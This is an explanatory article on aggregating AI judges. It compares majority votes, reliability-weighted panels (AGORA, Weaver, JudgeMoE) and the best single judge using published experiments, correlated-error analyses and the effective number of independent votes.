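When the arms were parallel, vibrating both arms instead of only the right one made the right arm's illusion about a fifth smaller. If people had averaged the two arms' positions, the illusion should have grown, because both arms would have felt too straight. Kigawa and colleagues think the brain partly relies on the difference between the arms' signals. Subtracting the second arm's signal resembles giving a negative weight to a judge whose errors are strongly correlated with those of a better judge.

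When the left arm was turned out to the side, vibrating it made little difference. Its signals were still reaching the brain, because a further experiment showed that vibrating an arm in this position produced a full illusion in that arm. The brain apparently used those signals to locate the other arm only when the two arms were lined up. The effect also complicates tests like the one by Wong and colleagues, because if a resting arm can influence where the tested arm feels to be, a one-handed measurement may not reflect that hand alone.

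### When the cues may have different causes

Sometimes it is right to ignore a cue. A flash and a bang from the same firework are both cues to its position. But a flash on the left and a bang on the right probably come from different events, and averaging their positions would give a point in between where nothing happened.

Negen and colleagues describe an experiment by Körding and colleagues (2007) on how people handle this problem. Körding's team presented a light and a sound 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees apart and asked people where the sound was. The farther the light was from the sound, the less it influenced the answer. Researchers call the underlying calculation causal inference. The observer estimates how likely the cues are to share a cause, and combines them only to that extent.

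The two essay judges, with independent errors of 10 and 12 points, can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the better judge always grades accuracy, but the weaker one grades style instead on half of the essays, without indicating which. When both grade accuracy, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 15.6 points. Suppose the standard deviation is 40 points when they grade different qualities, and that the style score is unrelated to accuracy. If the gaps follow bell curves, we can use the size of each gap to calculate how likely it is that both judges graded accuracy. The last two columns show how far the final score should move from the better judge's score toward the weaker judge's.

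| Gap between scores | Chance both graded accuracy | Pull under ordinary weighting | Pull under causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 71% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 30 points | 35% | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| 50 points | 3% | 20.5 | 0.7 |

With ordinary weighting, the weaker judge changes the combined score most when the scores are furthest apart, which is also when it is least likely to be scoring the right thing. Causal inference gives that judge almost no weight in those cases but keeps most of the benefit of combining when the scores are close.

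In a panel, different causes would mean that the judges are grading different things. One might read "helpful" as polite and another as correct, or one might have received only half of a long answer. The judge to follow is then the one grading what the developer wants to know, even if another is more reliable. Körding and colleagues asked people in their experiment about the sound, so when the cues seemed unrelated, people had reason to rely on hearing even if sight was more precise. A very large gap between judges is also a good reason to have a person check the item, since the instruction may be ambiguous or some text may be missing.

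### When the cues disagree on average

Two cues can have the same cause and still disagree consistently. If a person hears an object 2 degrees to the right of its true position and sees it 1 degree to the left, the two senses have a relative bias of 3 degrees. This bias is the gap that remains after averaging many occasions. Causal inference starts from the gap on a single occasion, which may be random.

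Negen and colleagues tested whether relative bias makes people less likely to combine cues. They asked 95 children aged 7 to 10 which of two surfaces sloped more. The children could use the surface's texture, the difference between their two eyes' views, or both. As a group, they were no more precise with both cues than with their better one. Only children whose relative bias was below the median of 18.6 degrees gained precision from having both. This correlation can't establish that bias caused the failure to combine, and bias and age together explained only about 8% of the variation in how much children gained. In a second experiment, adults located sights and sounds, and they combined the two more after training designed to reduce their relative bias. This is more direct evidence, though the researchers call their findings preliminary.

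Scarfe points out that combining cues can make estimates more precise but less accurate if one of the cues is biased. But, as in the example of the biased essay judges, ignoring the weaker cue reduces the overall error only if that cue has a large bias.

In a panel, the equivalent is a judge that consistently scores higher or lower than the others. A developer can measure a constant difference by having the judges score the same items, then shift one judge's scores to match another's. This removes that difference without discarding either judge or requiring human labels. But it may align an accurate judge with a lenient one, and the developer needs items with known correct answers to tell which was right.

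## Experiments where the best AI judge matched or beat the panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early argument for panels of AI judges. It tested a panel of three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and decided whether the other model's answer was correct. The panel's majority verdict agreed with human graders better than GPT-4's did, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

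GPT-4 was the usual judge at the time, but not the best one available for this task. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
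| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel scored slightly higher than its own best member on two datasets and slightly lower on the third. On Natural Questions, the panel beat GPT-4 by 0.136, but Haiku alone beat GPT-4 by 0.122. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score on that dataset to 0.725, so much of the gap came from the prompt.

The panel had a clearer advantage when the task was to rank chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.883 for the best single judges. Its errors were also the most consistent across models. On one dataset, its error in estimating a model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

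### Nine judges on four datasets

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a larger panel with its best member. The panel's nine models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

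Labelling sentences only approximates judging, so Kohli added 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the models choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Percentage correct | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene procedure | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
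| Votes weighted by correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, the panel and the best judge effectively tied, with a gap of 0.2 points, or two items. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5, 2.5 and 2.8 points. The last row comes from a simulation in which the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently on items of similar difficulty. The real panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated one.

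In Kohli's experiment, the judges often made the same mistakes. All nine agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, though the panel was still right more often when unanimous (90.9%) than when at least one judge dissented (63.1%).

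Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 49 people choose one label and 48 choose another, nine models that choose the second label are all marked wrong. No judge chose the correct label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those items were in the third that divided people most. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the judges' errors were slightly more correlated on RewardBench, which has definite answers, than on MNLI.

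### The effective number of votes

Kohli summarises the problem as an effective number of votes, using a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Give each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. Suppose these marks have the same variance, v, for all k judges, and the same correlation, φ, for every pair. The average of the k marks then has a variance of

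(kv + k(k − 1)φv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

With n independent judges the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The figures for SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench were 2.35, 2.48 and 1.99. Five judges already provide 1.96 votes on MNLI, and even an unlimited supply of similar judges would provide only 2.56, because the total approaches 1/0.391 as judges are added.

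Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' output hardly affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the result worse, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 newer models on the same three inference tasks and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. They also found that the models' split of votes matched the split among the 100 people about as closely as the votes of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would.

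A panel can be more accurate than any of its judges even when its effective number of votes is low. Nine independent judges that are each right 70% of the time reach 90.1% by majority vote, as in the Condorcet example. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391 because some items are harder than others for every judge, a standard model (the beta-binomial) gives about 74%, which is still higher than the 70% each judge reaches alone.

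Voting gave the MNLI panel a similar gain, adding 4.5 points to its members' average accuracy of 67.5%. The best judge was already 4.3 points above that average, so the panel only tied with it.

The result therefore depends on how much more accurate the best judge is than the others. For numerical scores with this much correlation, the best of nine judges beats a plain average if its typical error is less than about two-thirds of the others'. If the judges were independent, its error would have to be less than about one-third of theirs.

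A panel can outperform its best judge even when its votes are worth only two or three independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling product data, uses 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors have a mean correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperforms every one of them. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that an average correlation can hide the items on which a new judge would help. One vote changes a majority verdict only when the other votes are almost evenly split, and a judge could be fairly independent on those items even if it agrees with the panel on all the others.

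### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies reduced the correlation between judges only slightly in Kohli's panel. The two pairs from the same company had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.389. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for sets of seven chosen from the nine judges. The better judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

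Two same-company pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared company well. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, partly because some of its judges were the same model with a different prompt. So a judge from a new family is usually a better addition than another version of one already on the panel, but its votes are still far from independent of the other judges' votes.

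Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency among models answering multiple-choice questions. They used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, when random choices would match 13% of the time. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. (Random choice is a generous baseline for this. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who have never met would also tend to pick them.)

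More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the second leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase of about 5.5 percentage points in expected agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. If the pattern holds for judges, a developer who picks a panel from the top of a leaderboard will tend to get judges that make similar mistakes.

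*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can hurt a vote. Fifteen models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the study presents as knowledge that the group has but voting cannot recover. The figure is weak evidence for that claim, because fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time if every question had four options.

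Correlations between judges also depend on the answer key and on whether the researcher correlates scores or errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports the mean correlation among 13 judges as 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on a third with reference scores from GPT-4. These seem to be correlations between the judges' scores, not their errors. Judges' scores also correlate when the judges are right, so these figures can make a good panel look more redundant than it is.

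### Would better weights have helped?

Giving all the weight to the best judge closes 46% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The stable methods in the table close at most 11%, and Kohli concludes from this that the bottleneck is the correlated judges, not the method of combining them. But giving one judge all the weight is also a way of weighting the panel, so the methods Kohli tried missed much better weights.

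The accuracy-weighted vote could hardly have found them. Each judge's weight was its measured accuracy, and on MNLI the accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. With these weights, five votes always outweigh four, even if the five worst judges oppose the four best (3.30 to 2.78), and four votes always outweigh three. The weights could therefore change the result only on the 11 items where the leading labels tied, which explains why accuracy rose by just 0.2 points. AlphaNLI and RewardBench have two options per item, so nine judges can't tie, and there the weighted vote scored the same as the majority vote.

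When judges are independent, the optimal rule is to weight each one by the log-odds of its accuracy rather than in proportion to its accuracy. If one judge is right 95.5% of the time and another 85%, the better judge gets 12% more weight under accuracy weighting and 76% more under log-odds. With accuracy weighting, even a judge guessing between two options would get more than half the weight of the 95.5% judge. Kohli didn't test log-odds weights. On MNLI they would also have done little except break ties, because the judges were so similar, but they might have helped on the other datasets.

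Of the other two methods, the Dawid-Skene procedure can rate judges as reliable because they make the same errors. The correlation-based weights account for shared errors but not for how often each judge is right, so a poor judge with unusual mistakes can get a large weight. This may be why the correlation-based method did well on RewardBench and badly on AlphaNLI.

None of these methods used labelled items to learn both how accurate the judges were and how their errors overlapped. A rule that learned both could give one judge all the weight when that worked best, so with enough labels it shouldn't do noticeably worse than the best judge on new items of the same kind. Kohli's results are therefore evidence against majority voting and three particular alternatives, but they don't show how well a panel weighted by such a rule would have done.

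On one task in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of the judges scored 0.58, the best single judge 0.63, and a panel with weights fitted by regression 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The plain average was clearly worse than the best judge, while the weighted panel matched or slightly beat it.

A developer can also change which judges are on the panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two of them. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, the best replacement made the majority vote more accurate, by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The judges they added ranked between 11th and 32nd in accuracy, but helped because they made different mistakes. However, Li and colleagues picked the best panels from thousands of candidates and measured them on the same 1,000 items they used to pick them, so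 the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

### Knowing which judge is best

Kohli also used the correct answers to identify the best judge, and acknowledges that this gives that judge an advantage. Part of this advantage is luck. If all nine judges had been equally good on MNLI, the highest scorer would have scored about 1.7 points above its true accuracy on average. The effect is somewhat smaller on the other datasets, and too small to explain the best judge's lead there. On MNLI, the panel was therefore probably a little better than the judge it tied with.

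Choosing judges in hindsight can overstate a panel's performance too. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MNLI panel would have scored 73.3%, 1.5 points above the best judge, but a developer wouldn't have known in advance to leave Gemini out.

The best judge changed between datasets, which is a larger problem for the best-judge rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B and 72.0% for the panel. A developer who had chosen Claude for its record on the first two datasets would have done worse on MNLI than with a plain majority vote, even though MNLI and SNLI are the same kind of task. *Who Judges the Judge?* similarly reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the worst at judging whether it was complete.

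Testing the judges on the right task helps, but it takes a fair number of labels. Given how closely the nine judges were matched on MNLI, a developer who tested them all on 100 items and kept the winner would have ended up with a judge that was right about 69% of the time on average, roughly three points less than the panel. Choosing the best judge works better when one is well ahead, as one seems to have been on SNLI.

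### Small models, hard items and repeated runs

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels of small open models that run on a single graphics processor. The judges saw a question, the correct answer and a model's solution, and decided whether the solution was right. Phi-4, the best of 16 judges, was right on 89.55% of 64,824 solutions. The ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, so the best panel beat Phi-4 by 0.06 points, or about 39 solutions. That gain is half the standard error of 0.12 points, and picking the highest of ten scores favors a lucky panel.

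If the three judges in the best panel had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 96.8% of the time. The panel fell short of this partly because the top five judges came from only two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3.

The answer key may also explain some of the errors the judges shared in *SLMJURY*. A program extracted each solution's final answer and marked it correct or incorrect, and the judges were scored on whether they agreed with the program. All five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and between 87.8% and 88.0% on an easy science test. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the difficulty of the subject, but the judges had the correct answer in front of them and scored about 93% to 95% on WinoGrande, which also tests common sense. If the program misread some solutions, every judge that read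 them correctly would be marked wrong, which would also produce such similar scores. Laddha and colleagues accept that the program may misclassify a small fraction of answers. If the fraction is larger than they think, *SLMJURY* reveals little about how often the judges themselves err together.

When judges debated by criticising one another's verdicts and then voting again, the group did worse than its strongest member alone in every configuration. The best debate scored 87.04%, while its strongest member scored 87.81% alone.

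Voting also helps little on items that most judges get wrong. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), six models rated how plausible events were. The hardest cases were events that are odd but not absurd, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. People also disagreed most about these, and even the best model was right about only 57% of them. If most of a panel gives such an item the same wrong rating, a majority vote overrules any judge that got it right.

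A developer who prefers a single judge can also run it several times and take a majority vote. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how much repeated runs add by having models choose the better of two answers on 419 items, with randomness set fairly high. Errors in repeated runs of the same Qwen3 model were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five runs were worth at most 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, so five runs were worth 1.3 to 1.4 votes. The five different models in Kohli's panel were worth 1.96 votes on MNLI. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a sufficiently accurate second model usually adds more new information than another run of the first.

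Yang and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of items with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A judge that is right less than half the time on a two-way choice should get worse with more votes, and this one should have fallen to 43.1% with five independent runs, so the rise can't be the usual benefit of voting. The increase from one run to five is eight items, which could easily be chance.

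The correlation between runs can be used to predict how well a jury will do. Predictions that assumed independent runs were typically wrong by 8 to 9 percentage points, while those from the beta-binomial model, which used the measured correlation, were typically wrong by less than one point. A developer can therefore measure the correlation on a few hundred labelled items and estimate what a jury would gain before paying for it. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independence would predict.

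## Experiments where weighting AI judges by reliability won

Kohli's accuracy-based weights were similar for every judge, so they show little about what well-chosen weights can achieve. The weights differed much more in four other studies, where weighted panels usually beat a plain average and often beat a single judge. The comparison with a single judge depends heavily on how the researchers picked that judge.

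### How AGORA sets its weights

Ahn published AGORA in December 2026 as a way to weight judges without human labels. It uses the graded-response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969 for tests whose answers fall into ordered grades. Let θ be the true quality of an item, on a scale where the average item scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The chance that a judge gives the item a rating of k or higher is

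P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − βₖ))

The number α is the judge's discrimination, or how sharply its ratings respond to quality. A judge that rates at random has an α near zero. The β values are thresholds, one for each step on the scale, and a lenient judge has low ones. Because each judge has its own thresholds, a 4 from a severe judge can count as better evidence of quality than a 4 from a lenient one.

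Suppose two judges can only pass or fail answers, and both have their threshold at average quality (β = 0). The sharper judge has an α of 3 and the other an α of 1. If an answer is one standard deviation better than average, the sharper judge passes it 95% of the time and the other passes it 73% of the time. If p is a judge's chance of passing an answer, its verdict gets a weight of roughly α²p(1 − p). For an average answer, the weights are 2.25 and 0.25, so the sharper judge counts nine times as much. For the better answer, they are 0.41 and 0.20, so it counts only about twice as much. The sharper judge was almost certain to pass that answer, so its pass adds little information.

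With longer rating scales, the weight is still α² times a factor that depends on the item. Statisticians call this weight Fisher information, and it is approximately one over the variance of the quality estimate from a rating. AGORA is therefore a form of inverse-variance weighting, applied to hidden quality instead of the raw scores.

AGORA estimates α and β much as the Dawid-Skene procedure estimates accuracies, by alternating between estimating the items' quality and the judges' parameters. But that procedure ignores that ratings are ordered, so on a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge, while AGORA estimates five numbers. In one of Ahn's calculated examples, the Dawid-Skene procedure needs about 12 times as many items to reach the same accuracy. AGORA also learns how different qualities are correlated, so a summary's coherence ratings can help to estimate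 its relevance.

### How many items the weights need

Estimated weights have to earn back the cost of estimating them. Ahn measures a method's accuracy by the squared correlation between its scores and true quality. With N items, errors in AGORA's estimates reduce this accuracy by about κ/N, where κ depends on the panel. A plain average falls short of the ideal by a fixed amount, Δ, however many items there are. AGORA therefore overtakes the average at about

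N = κ/Δ

To see how this number depends on the judges, Ahn uses a simpler model in which a judge's reliability is the correlation between its ratings and true quality. The spread, δ, is the standard deviation of the judges' reliabilities divided by their mean. When the spread is small, Δ is proportional to δ², so the number of items needed is proportional to 1/δ².

Suppose five judges have reliabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The ideal weights range from 8% for the weakest judge to 39% for the strongest, and they give the panel an accuracy of 0.793. A plain average gives 0.744, and the best judge alone gives only 0.64, the square of 0.8. The theory predicts that estimated weights have an even chance of beating the plain average with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. In simulations of these five judges, estimated weights beat it 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% of the time with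 100.

If the reliabilities ran only from 0.5 to 0.7, the spread would be half as large and estimating the weights would take four times as many items, or about 90 for an even chance and 210 for a 90% chance. Perfect weights would add only 0.012 to the accuracy, instead of 0.049. The ideal weights for the two essay judges also took longest to estimate when they mattered least.

The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the item's quality. It also compares weighting only with a plain average, so it doesn't show when weighting would beat using the best judge alone.

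### AGORA against the simpler rules

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The panels rated 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 360 dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and 19,725 translated passages (WMT22). The table gives the rank correlation between each rule's scores and human ratings, which is 1 if both put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last row is calculated from the ten judges' individual results, assuming a developer uses labels to find the best judge in each panel.

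| Rule | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Judge that agrees most with the others | 0.560 | 0.672 | 0.415 |
| Average without the judge that agrees least | 0.562 | 0.710 | 0.437 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.559 | 0.713 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |
| Best judge in the panel, chosen with labels | 0.553 | 0.689 | 0.427 |

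AGORA came first on every benchmark, but simpler rules achieved much of its gain. The inverse-variance weights, which Ahn based on how much each judge disagreed with the others, achieved 38% to 64% of AGORA's improvement over the average. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others did about as well. With only 50 items, AGORA still led on the first two benchmarks, but the two simpler rules beat it on WMT22 by 0.001 and 0.002.

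Not all of AGORA's gain comes from weighting by reliability, because the model also corrects for leniency and shares information between qualities. When Ahn added these parts one at a time, the reliability weights contributed 0.013 on SummEval, 0.015 on Topical-Chat and 0.004 on WMT22. These are small gains, but they were consistent. Using all the items, AGORA beat the plain average in at least 96% of panels on each benchmark. (The panels all come from the same ten judges, so they are far from 100 independent tests.)

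The single judge in Ahn's comparison is the one that agrees most with the rest of its panel. It is chosen without labels, which makes the comparison with AGORA fair but makes this a weak version of the best-judge rule. On Topical-Chat and WMT22, it did worse than the calculated result for a judge chosen with labels. On SummEval it did better, probably because the agreement rule can pick a different judge for each quality, such as coherence or fluency, while the calculation uses one judge for all of them. A developer who used labels to pick the best judge for each quality would score at least 0.560 and might match AGORA.

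Gemma 4 31B was the best judge on all three benchmarks, with correlations of 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432. A developer who knew this could have used Gemma alone and nearly matched AGORA's average result on SummEval with a fifth of the judgments. But only about half of the random panels would include Gemma, and those panels probably did better than AGORA's average.

The weights matter much more when a panel contains useless judges. Ahn added eight judges that rated at random to panels of five or seven, using 50 items at a time. On SummEval, the plain average fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA fell only from 0.550 to 0.548. Random ratings are an easy case, though, because they agree with no other ratings, unlike those from judges that share a bias.

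### Weaver and its 33 verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more uneven panel. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each problem, and 33 reward models and LLM judges scored them so that the researchers could select one. These verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they selected a correct answer.

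Learned weights raised the share of correct selections by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. The researchers fitted these weights using the correct answers to all of the test problems, so the gain shows what good weights could achieve rather than what a developer should expect. With labels for only 1% of the problems, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, logistic regression, which learns a weight for each verifier from labelled answers, selected a correct answer 70.5% of the time with that few labels. Llama's first answer, without any verifier, was correct 78.0% of the time. One percent of MATH500 is five problems, which is far too few to set 33 weights.

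The researchers' remedy, Weaver, estimates the verifiers' accuracies mostly from their agreement. It converts every score to a pass or fail and drops verifiers that pass or fail nearly everything. It then looks for the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of verifiers agrees, much as the three products gave the accuracies of judges A, B and C. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers. Finally, it combines the verdicts into a probability that each answer is correct and selects the answer with the highest probability. Weaver still requires labels for about 1% of the problems to estimate how many answers are correct and where to set the pass marks.

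| Method of selecting an answer | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 49.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain average of RewardBench's top ten | 75.4% | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| Best reward model, chosen in hindsight | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| Plain average of the five best reward models, chosen in hindsight | 95.4% | 64.1% | 87.3% |
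| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% |
| At least one of the 100 answers is correct | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% |

Weaver beat the best reward model by about 14 points on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 8 points on the general questions in MMLU Pro. On MATH500 it scored one point lower. The best LLM judge scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the best reward model but 11 points below Weaver.

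A developer wouldn't know which reward model was best on a new task, so a realistic choice would be the one ranked first on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On MATH500, that model was 16 points worse than the best one. Weaver easily beat the top-ranked RewardBench model on all three benchmarks.

Weaver's lead over a plain average is smaller than it appears in the table, because the average in the fourth row uses only ten reward models, chosen for their performance on RewardBench. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with a plain average of the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

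Much of Weaver's success also comes from dropping some verifiers entirely. Without that step, it scored 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, worse than the best reward model alone. Removing verifiers that passed or failed almost everything raised the score to 72.7%. On MATH500, removing only those that failed almost everything worked better than removing both kinds (93.4% versus 90.8%). The best rule for dropping verifiers therefore depends on the task, and a developer without labels might not choose it.

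The study also tests whether the benefit comes from using different verifiers or simply from having more scores. Running the best reward model with five different prompts gave 93.2%, 55.3% and 82.5%, no better overall than running it once. Averaging five different reward models, which also uses five scores per answer, did better on every benchmark.

Running all 33 verifiers takes a lot of computing power, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used less than a thousandth of the computing power for verification. Researchers can thus use a panel to train a single small judge, provided that the new items resemble those it was trained on.

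### Choosing among rules with ten labels

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of reaching a verdict when a developer has about ten labelled examples, in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*. Their 26 tasks involved checking whether a room plan or poster matched a description, such as a bedroom with symmetric nightstands. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 small checking programs for each task. The researchers either combined the programs' verdicts, using majority vote, logistic regression or Weaver, or followed only the program that did best on the labelled examples.

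Each program applies fixed geometric tests that a language model wrote in advance, so the programs are not AI judges. But the researchers also ran the four rules on actual AI judges, using GPT-5.4, LLaVA, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. These judges received the layout as data in one version of the test and an image in another.

The table shows F1 scores, which are high only when a rule accepts most of the good layouts and few of the bad ones. A perfect rule scores 1.

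| Verifiers and task | Majority | Logistic regression | Best on labels | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, rooms | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Programs, posters | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Judges given data, rooms | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Judges given data, posters | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Judges given images, rooms | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Judges given images, posters | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

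With programs, Weaver had the best average in both domains and the best score on 18 of the 26 tasks, counting ties. With AI judges, trusting only the best one beat Weaver in all four comparisons. The judges were poor at this task, and Weaver depends on most of its sources being better than guessing. There were also only four judges, so Weaver had few to select from.

Zhang and colleagues found that Weaver failed on the programs with its usual way of dropping verifiers, so they first used the labelled examples to remove weak programs. They describe this filter as part of Weaver, but a majority vote of the filtered programs might also have done better than a majority vote of all 50. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of the filter.

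The best program's lead over the majority vote on posters comes from just two of the 13 tasks. On those two, the majority vote scored 0.06 and 0.20, while the best program scored 0.95 and 0.96. Over the other 11 tasks, both averaged 0.70. Zhang and colleagues explain that a majority vote does badly when most programs are too strict, because together they reject nearly every good layout. Using a single program with a sensible standard avoids this, as does giving such programs more weight in the vote.

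Ten labels were enough to find a fairly good program, but not reliably. Following the best program was the top rule on five tasks and the worst on eight. Even with 50 labels, neither this rule nor logistic regression consistently caught up with Weaver.

### Weights that change from item to item

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) learns its weights from human labels and lets them vary between items. Its six judges are small open models. Each gives a probability for every possible score, so the system can distinguish a judge that puts 90% probability on a 4 from one that splits it among 3, 4 and 5. A small neural network takes these probabilities as input and assigns each judge a weight for that item.

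JudgeMoE then takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each score. This favors scores the judges agree on, but one judge can nearly rule out a score by giving it a very low probability. If two equally weighted judges assign probabilities of 50% and 0.01% to the correct score, the geometric mean is 0.7%, compared with 25% for an ordinary average. After doing this for every score, the system rescales the combined probabilities to add up to 100% and calculates the expected score.

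The researchers tested JudgeMoE in 16 cases, each a dataset paired with a rating scale. Its rank correlation with human scores was on average 0.039 higher than the strongest single judge's, and it beat that judge in 12 cases. In the ten original cases the average gain was 0.042, but the uncertainty range included zero. The researchers then held the design fixed and added six more cases, where the average gain works out at about 0.035. The overall result is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but some cases share items, so the evidence is weaker than 16 separate tests would provide.

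This is stronger evidence against the best-judge rule than most of the other results, because the panel won on average even against whichever judge turned out to be strongest in each case. That judge was identified only in hindsight, so the comparison favoured it and let it benefit from lucky scores.

It is less clear that the weights need to change from item to item. Liu and colleagues also tried fixed weights that account for the size and correlation of the judges' errors. JudgeMoE scored 0.025 higher on average and won in nine of the 16 cases, but chance could explain the difference. On the dialogue dataset Topical-Chat, the fixed weights did better.

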